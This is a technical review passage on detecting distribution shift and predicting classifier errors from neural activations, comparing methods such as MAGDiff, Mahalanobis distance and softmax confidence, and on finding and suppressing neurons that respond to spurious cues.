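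Liu and colleagues tested how much the activation, the gradient of the class scores and the confidence term each contribute to the state, using the ImageNet ResNet-50. In the last block of layers, using all three gave an AUROC of 94.57%, while using any two gave between 87.9% and 89.5%. Softmax confidence gave 85.2%, so the version without the confidence term still beat it, but by no more than about 4 points instead of 9. This supports the idea that activations contain additional information about unfamiliarity, but NAC's headline results overstate how much of it comes from activations alone. All these AUROC figures measure OOD detection, so they don't show whether NAC can separate right answers from wrong ones.

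### Ranking models by coverage

Liu and colleagues also used coverage to predict which version of a network will be most accurate on unfamiliar data. They reasoned that a network is less likely to fail if its training data cover a wider range of neuron states. The score for a model is the coverage over all possible states, averaged over its neurons:

G = (1/N) × Σ ∫₀¹ Φₙ(s) ds.

With a histogram, the integral is the average coverage of the bins. For the neuron in the example, it is (0.10 + 0.50 + 1 + 1 + 0.15)/5 = 0.55. The calculation requires no OOD images.

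They tested the coverage score on four datasets from DomainBed, a benchmark in which a network trains on some kinds of images, such as photographs and cartoons, and must then classify another kind, such as sketches. They saved each network every 300 training steps and ranked the saved versions either by coverage or by accuracy on held-out images of the kinds used in training. For ViT-B-16, coverage had an average rank correlation of 0.41 with accuracy on the new kind of image, compared with 0.30 for accuracy on the held-out images. For a ResNet-50, the figures were 0.50 and 0.49.

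Choosing a version by coverage instead of accuracy on familiar images raised the average OOD accuracy by only 0.2 to 1.1 percentage points across four architectures, and on one dataset it lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy by 1.3 points. The experiment compared versions from a single training run, so it doesn't show that coverage can rank networks with different designs or training data. Liu and colleagues also chose the coverage score's settings by how well it tracked accuracy on familiar images, so the two criteria were not independent.

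### Detecting a shift in a whole dataset

A hospital with a new scanner may want to know whether its images have changed as a group, even if no single image looks unusual. *MAGDiff* (Arnal, Hensel and colleagues, 2024) tests for such a change by checking whether two sets of images come from the same distribution.

MAGDiff starts with an activation graph, in which each connection between two layers has a value equal to the sending neuron's activation multiplied by the connection's weight. In an example from Arnal and colleagues, two neurons each connect to three others. The first has an activation of 1 and weights of −1, 2 and 3, so its connections have the values −1, 2 and 3. The second has an activation of −2 and weights of 0, 4 and −2, so its connections have the values 0, −8 and 4.

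The method then proceeds as follows.

1. It averages the activation graphs of the training images in each class.
2. For each new image, it calculates the distance to every class's average graph. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. If the average graph for cats has the values −1, 2 and 3 for the first neuron and 0, −4 and 2 for the second, the distance in the example is √(4² + 2²) = 4.47.
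3. For each class, it compares the distances in the new set with those in a familiar set, using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. The test finds the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. If the familiar distances are 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the new ones are 3, 4, 5 and 6, half the familiar distances and none of the new ones are at most 2, so the gap is 0.5.
4. It reports a shift if any class gives a small enough p-value, the probability of so large a gap without a shift. With ten classes, the limit is 0.05/10 = 0.005, which keeps the overall rate of false alarms below about 5%.

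Because the weights are the same for every image, the graph distance is just an ordinary distance between activations in which neurons with larger outgoing weights count for more. In the example, the second neuron's output differs from the cat average by 1, and the length of its outgoing weight vector is √(0² + 4² + 2²) = 4.47, which gives the same result.

Arnal and colleagues compared MAGDiff with black box shift detection, which applies the same statistical test to the network's class probabilities. The table shows how often each method detected a shift in samples of 100 handwritten digits when half the images in the shifted set had been altered at the fourth of six intensity levels.

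| Alteration | MAGDiff | Class probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 93.3% | 17.6% |
| Blur | 63.1% | 0.4% |
| Rotation, zoom and similar changes | 78.5% | 11.5% |

Across datasets, alterations and intensities, MAGDiff detected an average of 40.7% of shifts with samples of 100 images and 80.4% with samples of 1,000. Using the class probabilities instead, the averages were 24.7% and 59.2%. One likely reason is that a network can classify a slightly blurred digit with almost the same confidence as a sharp one, even though the network's activations have changed.

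MAGDiff did not always outperform class probabilities. On Fashion-MNIST, it detected 44.9% of shifts using the last layer and 53.7% using a layer further from the output, compared with 46.2% for class probabilities. It brought no improvement when only the class proportions changed. Arnal and colleagues had expected this, because class probabilities already summarize the network's information about the labels. They also altered the images artificially, so the results may not carry over to shifts caused by a new scanner or camera.

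A detected shift isn't necessarily harmful. MAGDiff reliably detected blur in images of handwritten digits and clothing even when the blur barely affected the network's accuracy.

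## Whether activation scores find errors better than output confidence

Detectors can flag unfamiliar data that the network still classifies correctly, as MAGDiff did with harmless blur. Most of the detectors described so far outperformed softmax confidence at separating familiar from unfamiliar data, but a hospital or a carmaker usually wants to know which answers are wrong, and softmax confidence is much harder to beat at that task.

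### Distance from the training data

Many activation scores measure how far a new input lies from the training data. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance, which compares an input's activations with the average activations of each class and allows for how much they normally vary. The squared distance to class c is

(h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c),

where h is the list of penultimate-layer activations and μ_c is the class average. The covariance matrix Σ records how much each neuron varies within a class and which neurons vary together. The detector takes the distance to the nearest class and flags the input if that distance is large. If the neurons vary independently, the calculation is simple: divide each neuron's difference from the average by its standard deviation, square the results and add them up.

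Suppose a cat-and-dog classifier has two neurons in this layer, whose activations have standard deviations of 1 and 0.5. The first neuron's activation averages 1 for cats and 5 for dogs, while the second's averages 1 for both. Only the first neuron affects the class scores, and the cat score minus the dog score is 4 × (3 − first activation).

| Image | Activations | Squared distance to cats | Squared distance to dogs | Confidence in "cat" |
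|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal that could be either | 2.8, 1.0 | 3.24 | 4.84 | 0.69 |
| Cat in a costume | 1.0, 2.5 | 9 | 25 | 0.9997 |

A distance detector would flag the correctly classified cat in a costume before the ambiguous animal, which the network is much more likely to have misclassified. A confidence threshold would flag the ambiguous animal first. But if the activations in the second row came from an airplane, the distance detector would detect an error that the confidence threshold missed.

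### What a classifier has no reason to learn

Li and colleagues argue that scores such as the Mahalanobis distance cannot reliably detect out-of-distribution inputs, because a classifier learns only what separates its known classes. An unfamiliar input can therefore produce ordinary activations. In their clearest example, they trained a network that distinguished airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then showed it dogs. The network didn't need to learn features that separate cats from dogs, and its activations for the two overlapped almost entirely. The Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

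They also studied two convolutional networks and two vision transformers trained on ImageNet, and traced the errors of the Mahalanobis distance to two main causes. One is that familiar and unfamiliar images can produce indistinguishable activations. To estimate how often this happens, the researchers trained an "oracle" and tested it on held-out images. The oracle is a linear classifier that learns from both ID and OOD activations, whereas a real detector has no examples of the OOD data. Even the oracle could not clearly separate the harder datasets, and Li and colleagues called its remaining error irreducible. On ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs from classes outside ImageNet's 1,000, this error was still above 5% for the largest version of DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on internet-scale data.

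"Irreducible" is too strong a word for the oracle's error, because the oracle is a linear classifier and can only draw a flat boundary. If unfamiliar activations surrounded the familiar ones, a linear classifier could do no better than chance, while a distance score would separate them perfectly. The oracle also used only the penultimate layer, whereas neuron activation coverage got most of its signal on CIFAR-100 from earlier layers. The oracle's error is still a useful estimate of how much information the penultimate layer lacks.

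The other cause is that most of a layer's activity is irrelevant to any particular shift. Li and colleagues applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which activations vary most, to the ID and OOD activations together. They then kept the leading 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever number gave the Mahalanobis distance its highest AUROC. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average, but choosing the number also requires the OOD data.

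A hypothetical example shows why irrelevant directions do so much harm. Suppose activations vary independently in 768 directions, and unfamiliar images differ from familiar ones in only one of them, by three standard deviations. A linear classifier that uses only that direction has an AUROC of 0.98. The Mahalanobis distance has an AUROC of about 0.56, because it also adds up the chance variation in the other 767 directions, which mostly hides the difference. Keeping only 32 directions, including the useful one, would raise its AUROC to about 0.76.

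The developer cannot know in advance which directions to keep. On a small vision transformer, the directions that helped detect ImageNet-OOD images made the detector worse at recognising textures and nature photographs as unfamiliar.

### Confidence has the same weakness

Li and colleagues criticise output confidence just as strongly. They trained a small network to distinguish cars from trucks, then showed it dogs. It labelled the dogs as trucks with high confidence, nearly the same as for real trucks, so no threshold could separate the two. Across 14 larger models and three OOD datasets, an average of 66.5% of unfamiliar images passed a softmax threshold that accepted 95% of familiar ones. For a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, 95.6% of sentence pairs from an unfamiliar source also passed.

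Familiar images can also have low confidence, because many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes and have no single right label. Li and colleagues found that confidence-based scores separated these photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Adding the softmax score to the Mahalanobis distance helped some models detect textures, but gave no clear advantage on the other two datasets.

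This argument is about OOD detection, and only part of it applies to failure prediction. If the network confidently calls a dog a truck, a user would want to catch the error, and a confidence score would not flag it. But low confidence on a photograph with two objects is a useful warning, because the network may well choose the wrong one.

### Tests on errors

Jaeger and colleagues used a benchmark called FD-Shifts to compare how well softmax confidence, the Mahalanobis distance, trained error predictors and several other scores predict failures. Some of the scores used Monte Carlo dropout, which repeats a prediction with different neurons randomly switched off and averages the results. The benchmark covers six image-classification tasks, including identifying animals in wildlife-camera photos and classifying tissue slides from hospitals. Depending on the task, the test images were familiar,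 corrupted, from new subtypes of known classes, or from new classes.

No published alternative beats softmax confidence across the whole range of failures. The table compares softmax confidence with the Mahalanobis distance on the same kind of vision transformer. The figures show AURC, the average error rate among accepted answers, as a percentage, so lower is better.

| Test | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis distance |
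|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, familiar images | 1.42 | 2.14 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted images | 6.90 | 8.34 |
| CIFAR-100, new subtypes of known classes | 7.00 | 15.80 |
| Tissue slides, shifted data | 6.25 | 9.51 |
| CIFAR-100, new classes from CIFAR-10 | 23.8 | 21.9 |
| CIFAR-100, new classes from Tiny ImageNet | 25.5 | 22.2 |
| CIFAR-100, house numbers as new classes | 45.6 | 47.0 |

Softmax confidence had a lower AURC than the Mahalanobis distance in all 12 of the benchmark's tests without new classes. The Mahalanobis distance was better in most tests with new classes.

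The exception arose because Jaeger and colleagues removed misclassified familiar images from the new-class tests. The network was then wrong on all the new-class images and no others, so finding its errors was the same task as finding unfamiliar images.

FD-Shifts is limited evidence against activation scores in general, because its only distance-based score was the Mahalanobis distance, and the researchers tested that score only on vision transformers. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2026) extended the comparison to about 20 scores, including many that use activations, in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*. They tested a convolutional network and a vision transformer on four sets of classes, ranked the scores in each test, and identified groups of top scores whose ranks did not differ significantly.

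For errors on familiar images, scores calculated from the class probabilities led on both networks. The results for new classes depended on the network and on how much the new images differed from the training data:

- On the convolutional network, the energy score and the highest class score were among the leaders when the new images were similar to the training data. For more distant images, the best scores used the geometry of the activations, such as their similarity to a typical member of a class or their distance from the boundary between classes.
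- On the vision transformer, the most consistent scores used either gradients or reconstruction error, which measures how badly the main patterns in the training activations reproduce a new input's activations.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier attributed the difference to neural collapse, a state late in training in which the activations for each class cluster tightly around their average and the class averages spread out evenly. Distance from a class average is more informative near this state, and their convolutional networks came closer to it than their vision transformers, which kept more of the varied structure from earlier training on other images. A score that suits one architecture may therefore fail on another, as ASH and SCALE did.

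These results are consistent with those of FD-Shifts. The OOD datasets contained only new classes, and the researchers again excluded familiar errors from those comparisons. The study therefore gives no reason to prefer activation geometry when the camera or scanner changes but the classes stay the same.

### Why medical studies seem to disagree

*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) compared 24 detectors on 14 medical datasets, including cell images, surgical video frames and brain scans. The detectors that did best on ordinary photographs often did poorly on these. According to Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, feature-based scores did better than probability-based ones in most of the tests. They suggest this is because medical tasks tend to have fewer classes and less varied images.

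By contrast, *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger, 2023) found that no score consistently beat softmax confidence at detecting silent failures, which are wrong answers with high confidence. It tested nine scores on chest X-rays, skin lesions, lung nodules and microscope images of cells. Averaging softmax confidence over dropout runs was the best method overall, but the gain was small. On chest X-rays from a new source, averaging reduced the AURC from 23.1% to 22.1%.

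Under some shifts, no score worked well. For skin lesions, softmax confidence had an AURC of 0.5% on familiar data and 49.3% on lesion subtypes missing from the training data. The best score on those subtypes still had an AURC of 45.5%. Results also varied between similar shifts. One trained confidence score was the best on skin images from one clinic but worse than other scores on images from another.

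The two studies' results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies score detectors differently. In one of Gutbrod and colleagues' tests, a network identifies surgical instruments, and the detector has to separate clear video frames from smoky ones. The detector gets credit for flagging a smoky frame even if the network names the instrument correctly. In Bungert and colleagues' test, flagging such a frame would lower the detector's score, because a correct answer would rank below some wrong ones.

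Dangerous errors can also occur on images that a distance score would probably rate as familiar. In skin images from a new clinic, Bungert and colleagues found malignant lesions that were smaller, brighter and rounder than the malignant ones in the training data. The network's activations for some of these lesions lay deep among those for benign lesions, and some caused silent failures.

However, none of the three studies tested distance scores on errors after a shift. A hospital would need that evidence most. Bungert and colleagues did not test the Mahalanobis distance or any similar score. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) tested scores based on a network's intermediate representations and found that no advanced score consistently beat softmax confidence, but it included no distribution shifts.

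### Gains that come from recognising the test data

Some benchmark results are too optimistic even about OOD detection. Researchers often use OOD images to fit a detector's weights, then test it on other images from the same OOD dataset. A detector can pass this test by learning what that dataset looks like. For example, a detector fitted using photographs of textures may recognise new ones but miss other kinds of OOD images.

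In *Dataset identity, not novelty*, Lee and Kang (2026) measured this effect on 11 ImageNet networks and six CIFAR-100 architectures. They fitted each detector once with images from the dataset they would test it on and once with images from only the other OOD datasets. The table shows the average AUROC in percent.

| Detector | ImageNet, same dataset | ImageNet, other datasets | CIFAR-100, same dataset | CIFAR-100, other datasets |
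|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance score with no fitting | 89.13 | 89.13 | 80.84 | 80.84 |
| Linear, 13 summary measures | 92.09 | 90.15 | 85.23 | 80.42 |
| Linear, all activations | 98.91 | 91.65 | 94.51 | 74.70 |

On ImageNet, using all the activations appeared to add 9.8 points to the unfitted score, but the gain fell to 2.5 points on a new test dataset. On CIFAR-100, fitting made the detector worse. The detector in the last row is the same kind of model as Li and colleagues' oracle, so a developer could expect to keep little of an oracle's advantage.

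The loss has a geometric explanation. Suppose the average activations for an OOD dataset are L standard deviations from those for familiar data. A linear detector fitted to that dataset points directly from the familiar average to the OOD average and separates the two groups by L. A detector fitted to other datasets points in their average direction, at an angle θ to the first detector. It separates the groups by only L × cos θ, so the loss is L × (1 − cos θ).

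The angle depends on the detector's inputs. A detector that receives the distance to each named class can learn that texture photographs tend to land near one particular class, which doesn't help on other datasets. Sorting the distances by size prevents this because it removes the class names. Lee and Kang found an average cosine of 0.42 for inputs that identify the nearby class and 0.91 for inputs that don't. With L = 3, a detector fitted to the right dataset would have an AUROC of 0.98, while one fitted to other datasets would have 0.81 with the first kind of input and 0.97 with the second. Across the ImageNet networks, the formula's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.973 with the measured losses.

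Lee and Kang found one safe use of OOD data, which is to choose a single constant on a separate validation dataset. Doing so changed the result by at most 0.02 points. Their criticism therefore does not apply to every method with a tuned setting. For example, it does not apply to ReAct, which has one clipping threshold.

Benchmark errors can also make a good detector look bad. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) describes a detector for unfamiliar documents that had an AUROC of 0.326, far below chance. The test treated memos as out-of-distribution, but the network had trained on memos and the detector's reference data included them, so the detector correctly rated them as familiar. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the network, the AUROC was 0.911. A check of 24 standard dataset pairs found no sign that this mistake is common.

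Even with the mistake corrected, no detector without OOD labels matched a linear classifier that had access to them. The classifier had an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00 in 19 clean tests. This supports Li and colleagues' claim that a network can contain information about a shift that is unusable without examples of the shift.

### Judging a monitor by the errors it catches

In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that researchers should stop using OOD detection as a substitute for failure prediction. They define a model's scope as the set of inputs it answers correctly, and want a monitor to flag every input outside it. Most benchmarks have labeled test images, so it is easy to measure how well a monitor does this.

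Their main argument concerns a perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) detector, which always distinguishes familiar data from unfamiliar data. One of their networks classified 93.7% of the original CIFAR-10 test images correctly and 80.4% after a moderate increase in brightness. Given 1,000 images of each kind, it would make 63 errors on the originals and 196 on the brightened images. A perfect OOD detector would reject all the brightened images, so it would catch 196 of the 259 errors (76%) but also reject 804 correct answers.

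Guérin and colleagues simulated such a detector with two network architectures and 27 OOD datasets. When the OOD images came from new classes, every alarm was correct, but in most cases the detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors. All the missed errors were on familiar images. The detector missed a larger share of errors under covariate shifts and adversarial attacks.

The share of errors that an OOD detector misses depends heavily on how common unfamiliar inputs are. Suppose a network receives 9,900 familiar images, of which it misclassifies 5%, and 100 images from new classes. It makes 495 errors on the familiar images and 100 on the new classes, so a perfect OOD detector catches only 17% of its errors. The same detector would catch a much larger share on a benchmark with equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images.

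Which monitor looks best also depends on whether the task is to detect OOD inputs or errors. Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors in 54 tests, and the rankings for the two tasks did not match. This does not always count against activation-based methods, since the benefit of ReAct's clipping was clearer when they measured errors. They also tested a monitor that draws a box around the training activations. When they left out the training images that the network had misclassified, the share of errors it caught rose from 75% to 77%, with almost no loss of precision. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) adopted the same distinction between OOD detection and error detection for aircraft that use cameras to help them land.

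### The case for detecting unfamiliar inputs

The best reply is that failure prediction is also limited, because developers can check how well confidence predicts errors only on labelled data, and the result may not hold after a shift. In Bungert and colleagues' skin-lesion task, a developer who measured an AURC of 0.5% on familiar data would have had no warning that it would rise to 49.3% on new subtypes. An OOD alarm can alert a user that an input lies outside the tested conditions, which can justify a human review even if the network's answer turns out to be right.

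Gutbrod and colleagues make a related argument for medicine. Privacy rules often limit training data, so it may be hard to build a network that works with every scanner. Detecting a change of scanner may therefore be more useful than trying to make the network robust to it.

There is also a theoretical defence. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) proved that a detector can learn to separate familiar from unfamiliar data without any OOD examples if the two are at least a minimum distance apart, or if they do not overlap and the probability density of either one varies smoothly. In both cases, the number of training examples it needs may depend on the data. Without such conditions, the task can be impossible even when the two never overlap, because a finite sample cannot show where the familiar data end.

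Despite this proof, a detector can still fail if it relies on an unsuitable classifier. Photographs of cats and dogs may be well separated as images, but the network for airplanes, cats and trucks gave them almost the same activations, so a detector that uses those activations cannot tell them apart. Li and colleagues accept that training on many more classes generally helps, but they found that it does not eliminate the gap.

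The case for OOD detectors is strongest where new classes are likely or where nobody has measured the network's accuracy under the new conditions. It justifies running an OOD detector, with its own limit on false alarms, alongside a confidence threshold but not in place of one, because the threshold is still better at finding ordinary errors.

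## Finding neurons that respond to misleading cues

OOD detectors and confidence thresholds don't explain what went wrong. Networks often fail because they rely on a spurious feature, such as the water around a duck, which is missing when the duck is in a field. Researchers look for such cues by inspecting the neurons that contribute most to predicting a class. They can then check the diagnosis by using it to cause a new error or to repair the network.

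### Labelling neurons as core or spurious

In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) called a visual feature "core" if it is always part of the object and "spurious" if it only tends to appear with the object. They looked for both kinds in an adversarially trained ResNet-50, meaning one trained to resist adversarial images. Neurons in such "robust" networks tend to respond to things people can recognise.

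1. For each class, they took the training images that the network assigned to it and averaged each penultimate-layer neuron's activation over them. They multiplied this average by the neuron's weight for the class, which gives its average contribution to the class score.
2. They kept the five neurons with the highest contributions.
3. For each neuron, they collected the five images that activated it most, with heatmaps of the regions responsible. They also altered the images to activate the neuron more strongly. This helps when a heatmap is ambiguous. In one case it covered both a cougar and some wires, and the altered image showed that the neuron responded to the wires.
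4. Five crowd workers judged whether the feature was part of the main object, a separate object or the background, and the majority decided.

Singla and Feizi did this for 232 classes, giving 1,160 neuron-class pairs. The workers judged the neuron spurious in 160 of them (14%). Ninety-three classes had at least one spurious neuron, and all five neurons were spurious for "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seat belt". The researchers picked classes with unusually high or low accuracy, so the 14% is not an estimate for ImageNet as a whole. Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, later extended the dataset to all 1,000 classes.

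Five images provide little evidence about a neuron, so Singla and Feizi collected the 65 training images of the class that activated each spurious neuron most and asked workers to compare the top five with the bottom five. For 152 of the 160 neurons, most workers agreed that the heatmaps highlighted the same feature in both groups.

The ranking does not depend on whether the network's answers were right. An earlier method by Singla and other colleagues picked neurons whose activations were associated with errors, but such a method misses any cue that has so far led to correct answers.

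### Damaging the cue

Singla and Feizi tested whether ordinary networks depend on these features by adding random noise to the highlighted regions. The noise was weak enough to leave the content recognisable. A standard ResNet-50 classified 95.4% of the images of drakes (male ducks) correctly. Noise on any of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5 points, while noise on a core region, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6 points.

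Drakes were an extreme case, but in 34 of the 93 classes, noise on some spurious feature lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some core feature. This criterion is lenient, since a class with two spurious and three core features has six pairs that could meet it. Across four standard networks, noise on spurious regions and noise on core regions lowered average accuracy by similar amounts, whereas a network that relied on the objects would lose much less accuracy from noise on their surroundings.

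This experiment tests image regions, not neurons. Workers labelled neurons in the robust network, but the noisy images were fed to other networks. The result is good evidence that the standard ResNet-50 uses the water to recognise drakes, but it doesn't identify which of that network's neurons respond to water.

### Showing the cue without the object

If a network relies on a cue strongly enough, the cue alone should make it give the wrong answer. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, called such a cue "harmful" and searched ImageNet for examples. One was the bird feeder in photographs of hummingbirds.

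They inspected combinations of neurons instead of single ones. For each class, they took the penultimate-layer activations for the class's training images, multiplied each one by the class's weight for that neuron, and applied principal component analysis to the results. Each component is a combination of neurons, and the components' contributions add up to the class score, apart from a constant.

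This approach can find a cue that appears in only some of the images. Suppose a feeder neuron has a weight of 1, and its activation is 4 in 15% of hummingbird images and 0 in the rest. Its average contribution is 0.6, so it ranks below a feather neuron whose contribution is always close to 1. But the variance of its contribution is 2.04, compared with 0.09 for a feather neuron with a standard deviation of 0.3, so a method that looks for variation will rank the feeder neuron first. Neuhaus and colleagues found that a feeder was in fact visible in about 15% of the training images. Examining the five neurons with the highest average contributions had not revealed this cue.

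For each component, they also generated an image by starting from plain grey and changing it to increase the component's contribution. It was a warning sign if the image showed a feeder but no bird and the network confidently labelled it "hummingbird". One researcher inspected ten components for each of the 1,000 classes in about 13 hours. After a second person had checked the findings, 322 spurious features in 233 classes remained.

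Neuhaus and colleagues then searched 9 million photographs for ones that strongly activated a spurious component but did not show the object. They found feeders without birds that four different networks all labelled "hummingbird", graffiti labelled "freight car", and plants labelled "koala". The networks labelled feeders "hummingbird" even when there were bees on them, although ImageNet has a class for bees. This is a demanding test of the diagnosis because features found in one robust network predicted errors by three ordinary networks on unaltered photographs. The result also suggests that the fault lies mainly in the training images that the networks share.

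The researchers turned 100 of the features into a benchmark, with 75 photographs for each. They measured how well a network's probability for a class separates real members of the class from photographs that show only the cue. The robust ResNet-50 had an average AUROC of 0.63, so in 37% of comparisons it gave a photograph of only the cue, such as a feeder without a hummingbird, a higher probability for the class than a photograph of a real member. Networks first trained on a larger version of ImageNet scored about 0.9. The benchmark doesn't measure how often these cues cause errors in practice, because it includes only photographs that at least two of the four original networks had misclassified.

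### Pasting the cue into a picture

A quicker test is to paste the suspected cue into an existing image. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) found cues for this test by mapping the activations of InceptionV1, an ImageNet classifier.

"Activation Atlas" ran a million images through the network and recorded a layer's activations at one random position in each. It arranged these records on a flat map with similar ones close together, divided the map into cells, and averaged the activations in each cell. For each cell, it generated a picture that would produce the average activations and estimated which classes those activations supported.

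In a comparison of the cells for "grey whale" and "great white shark", one picture on the shark side resembled both a shark's teeth and the red stitching of a baseball. Pasting a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale changed the network's answer to "great white shark", and pasting a larger one changed it to "baseball".

Carter and colleagues then tested dozens of patches on thousands of training images. The patches changed the answer to the intended class in about 2 in 5 images. Choosing the best corner and size for each image raised this to about half, though some of the increase may come from having more attempts. As a control, they compared each patch with one of random noise. The control is necessary because a baseball also hides part of the whale, and "great white shark" may already have been the network's second choice. They tested only one network, and noted that not every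 comparison of two classes reveals such a patch.

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, first described single neurons in words. Their program marks the image regions where a neuron's activation is in its top 0.5% and compares them with regions people have labelled, such as "water" or "blue". It then searches for the combination of labels, joined by "and", "or" and "not", that best matches the neuron's regions. The score is the area where the two overlap divided by the total area they cover together. If a neuron's regions cover 100 pixels, water covers 150, and 50 pixels belong to both, the score is 50/200 = 0.25.

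In a network that classifies scenes, longer descriptions raised the average score from 0.059 to 0.099, so even the better descriptions fitted loosely. They also cover only a neuron's highest activations, as La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, pointed out. Some were still good enough to predict errors:

- A neuron that supported "clean room" also responded to ice and igloos. Pasting an igloo into a picture of a corridor changed the answer to "clean room".
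- A neuron that supported "swimming hole" responded to water that wasn't blue. Colouring the water blue changed the answer to "grotto".
- In a language network that judges whether one sentence follows from another, a neuron that supported "contradiction" responded to the word "nobody". The network correctly judged that "The ladies are cooking" follows from a sentence about three women preparing a meal. When the researchers changed the second sentence to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", the network answered "contradiction", although the two sentences are compatible.

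The blue water misled several other networks trained on the same scenes, which points to a bias in the training data. The igloo did not mislead them, so that error was probably specific to one network. Mu and Andreas chose their examples by hand and gave no overall success rate. When they varied the size and position of the pasted objects, the igloo caused errors fairly reliably unless it was very small, while a fire escape pasted into a street did so less reliably.

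A successful paste shows that the neuron's description predicted an error on a natural photograph, which Deephys' experiment with coloured digits did not show. It doesn't prove that the described neuron caused the error, since adding the igloo changes the activations of many neurons. A direct test would add the igloo while holding that neuron at its original activation, and check whether the network returned to its original answer.

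### Retraining the last layer

Repair experiments usually measure worst-group accuracy, the network's accuracy on the group of images it classifies least accurately. In Waterbirds, a standard test, researchers pasted photographs of waterbirds and landbirds onto backgrounds of water or land, and each combination of bird and background is a group. About 95% of the training images pair the bird with its usual background, and only 56 of the 4,795 show a waterbird on land.

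Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) found in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* that a network can learn to recognise birds even if it relies on their backgrounds. A normally trained network had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on the usual test images but 93.7% on the same kinds of birds against plain grey. A network trained without any birds on the "wrong" background scored 38.4% and 94%.

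The information about the bird was therefore available, but the last layer gave too much weight to the background. Kirichenko and colleagues replaced that layer with one trained on a small set of images with equal numbers from each group, leaving the rest of the network unchanged. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds. On CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair and the misleading cue is the person's gender, it rose from 46.9% to 88.3%. Average accuracy fell by about 4 points on both, because the background and gender had been useful for the common groups.

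This repair requires someone to know the cue and label it in the small dataset. It doesn't require identifying any neurons, so its success is weak evidence that a diagnosis of particular neurons was correct.

### Suppressing neurons

Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025), in *NeuronTune*, proposed a repair that selects neurons without labels for the cue. For each class and each penultimate-layer neuron, they calculated

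score = median activation on misclassified images − median activation on correctly classified images.

This spuriousness score is unrelated to the one in Deephys. If a neuron's score is positive for any class, the method sets the neuron to zero and retrains the last layer without it.

Suppose most of the waterbirds that a network misclassifies are on land. A neuron that responds to trees might have a median activation of 0.8 for the misclassified waterbirds and 0.1 for the correctly classified ones, so its score is the difference, 0.7. A neuron that responds to water gets a positive score from the landbirds, because the misclassified landbirds are mostly over water. The method suppresses both neurons.

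The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent. The MultiNLI task is to classify how two sentences are related, and the cue is negation words. The CivilComments task is to classify whether a comment is toxic, and the cue is mentions of demographic groups.

| Dataset | Original network | Retraining only | Suppression and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6 | 82.7 | 92.2 |
| CelebA | 47.2 | 53.9 | 83.1 |
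| MultiNLI | 67.9 | 63.4 | 72.1 |
| CivilComments | 57.4 | 81.5 | 82.4 |

Suppression accounts for most of the gain on CelebA but less than a point on CivilComments, where nearly all of the gain came from retraining with equally common classes. The method also needs images that the network has not trained on. When Zheng and colleagues selected neurons from the training images instead, worst-group accuracy on CelebA was only 58.5%.

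Suppression has to be complete. One version of the method reached 87.3% on CelebA when the selected activations were multiplied by 0, but only 71.5% when they were multiplied by 0.2, which is no better than the 73.0% without suppression. This is probably because the retrained layer can make the weights five times larger and recover the original signal.

Other repairs change even less of the network. Neuhaus and colleagues removed only the positive contributions of spurious components from the class score, with no retraining. Suppose an image of a bee on a feeder scores 6 for "bee" and 9 for "hummingbird", with 4 of the 9 coming from the feeder component. Removing those 4 lowers the "hummingbird" score to 5, so the network answers "bee". The correction raised the robust ResNet-50's AUROC on their benchmark from 0.630 to 0.763 and lowered its ImageNet accuracy by 0.6 points. For one of the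 largest networks they tested, the AUROC rose only from 0.919 to 0.925. *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization* (2025) limits the repair to a single weight.

### What a repair proves

If accuracy improves when a network loses certain neurons, its last layer was probably using them in a harmful way. This is stronger evidence than the images that activate a neuron most, because it comes from an intervention, but it doesn't establish what the neurons respond to. In the Waterbirds example, a neuron for webbed feet would also get a positive score if the misclassified landbirds had feet that looked webbed, even though feet are part of the bird. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that a suppressed neuron may respond to more than a spurious cue. Comparing suppression with no suppression also doesn't show whether the choice of neurons mattered. Suppressing an equal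 number of random neurons would test that.

A repaired network can still depend on the cue. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) applied Kirichenko and colleagues' method to photographs of skin lesions. In the training data, nearly half of the benign lesions had a coloured patch on the skin beside them, and none of the malignant ones did. The table shows accuracy in percent.

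| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3 | 77.7 |
| Benign, patch | 100 | 95.8 |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4 | 85.8 |
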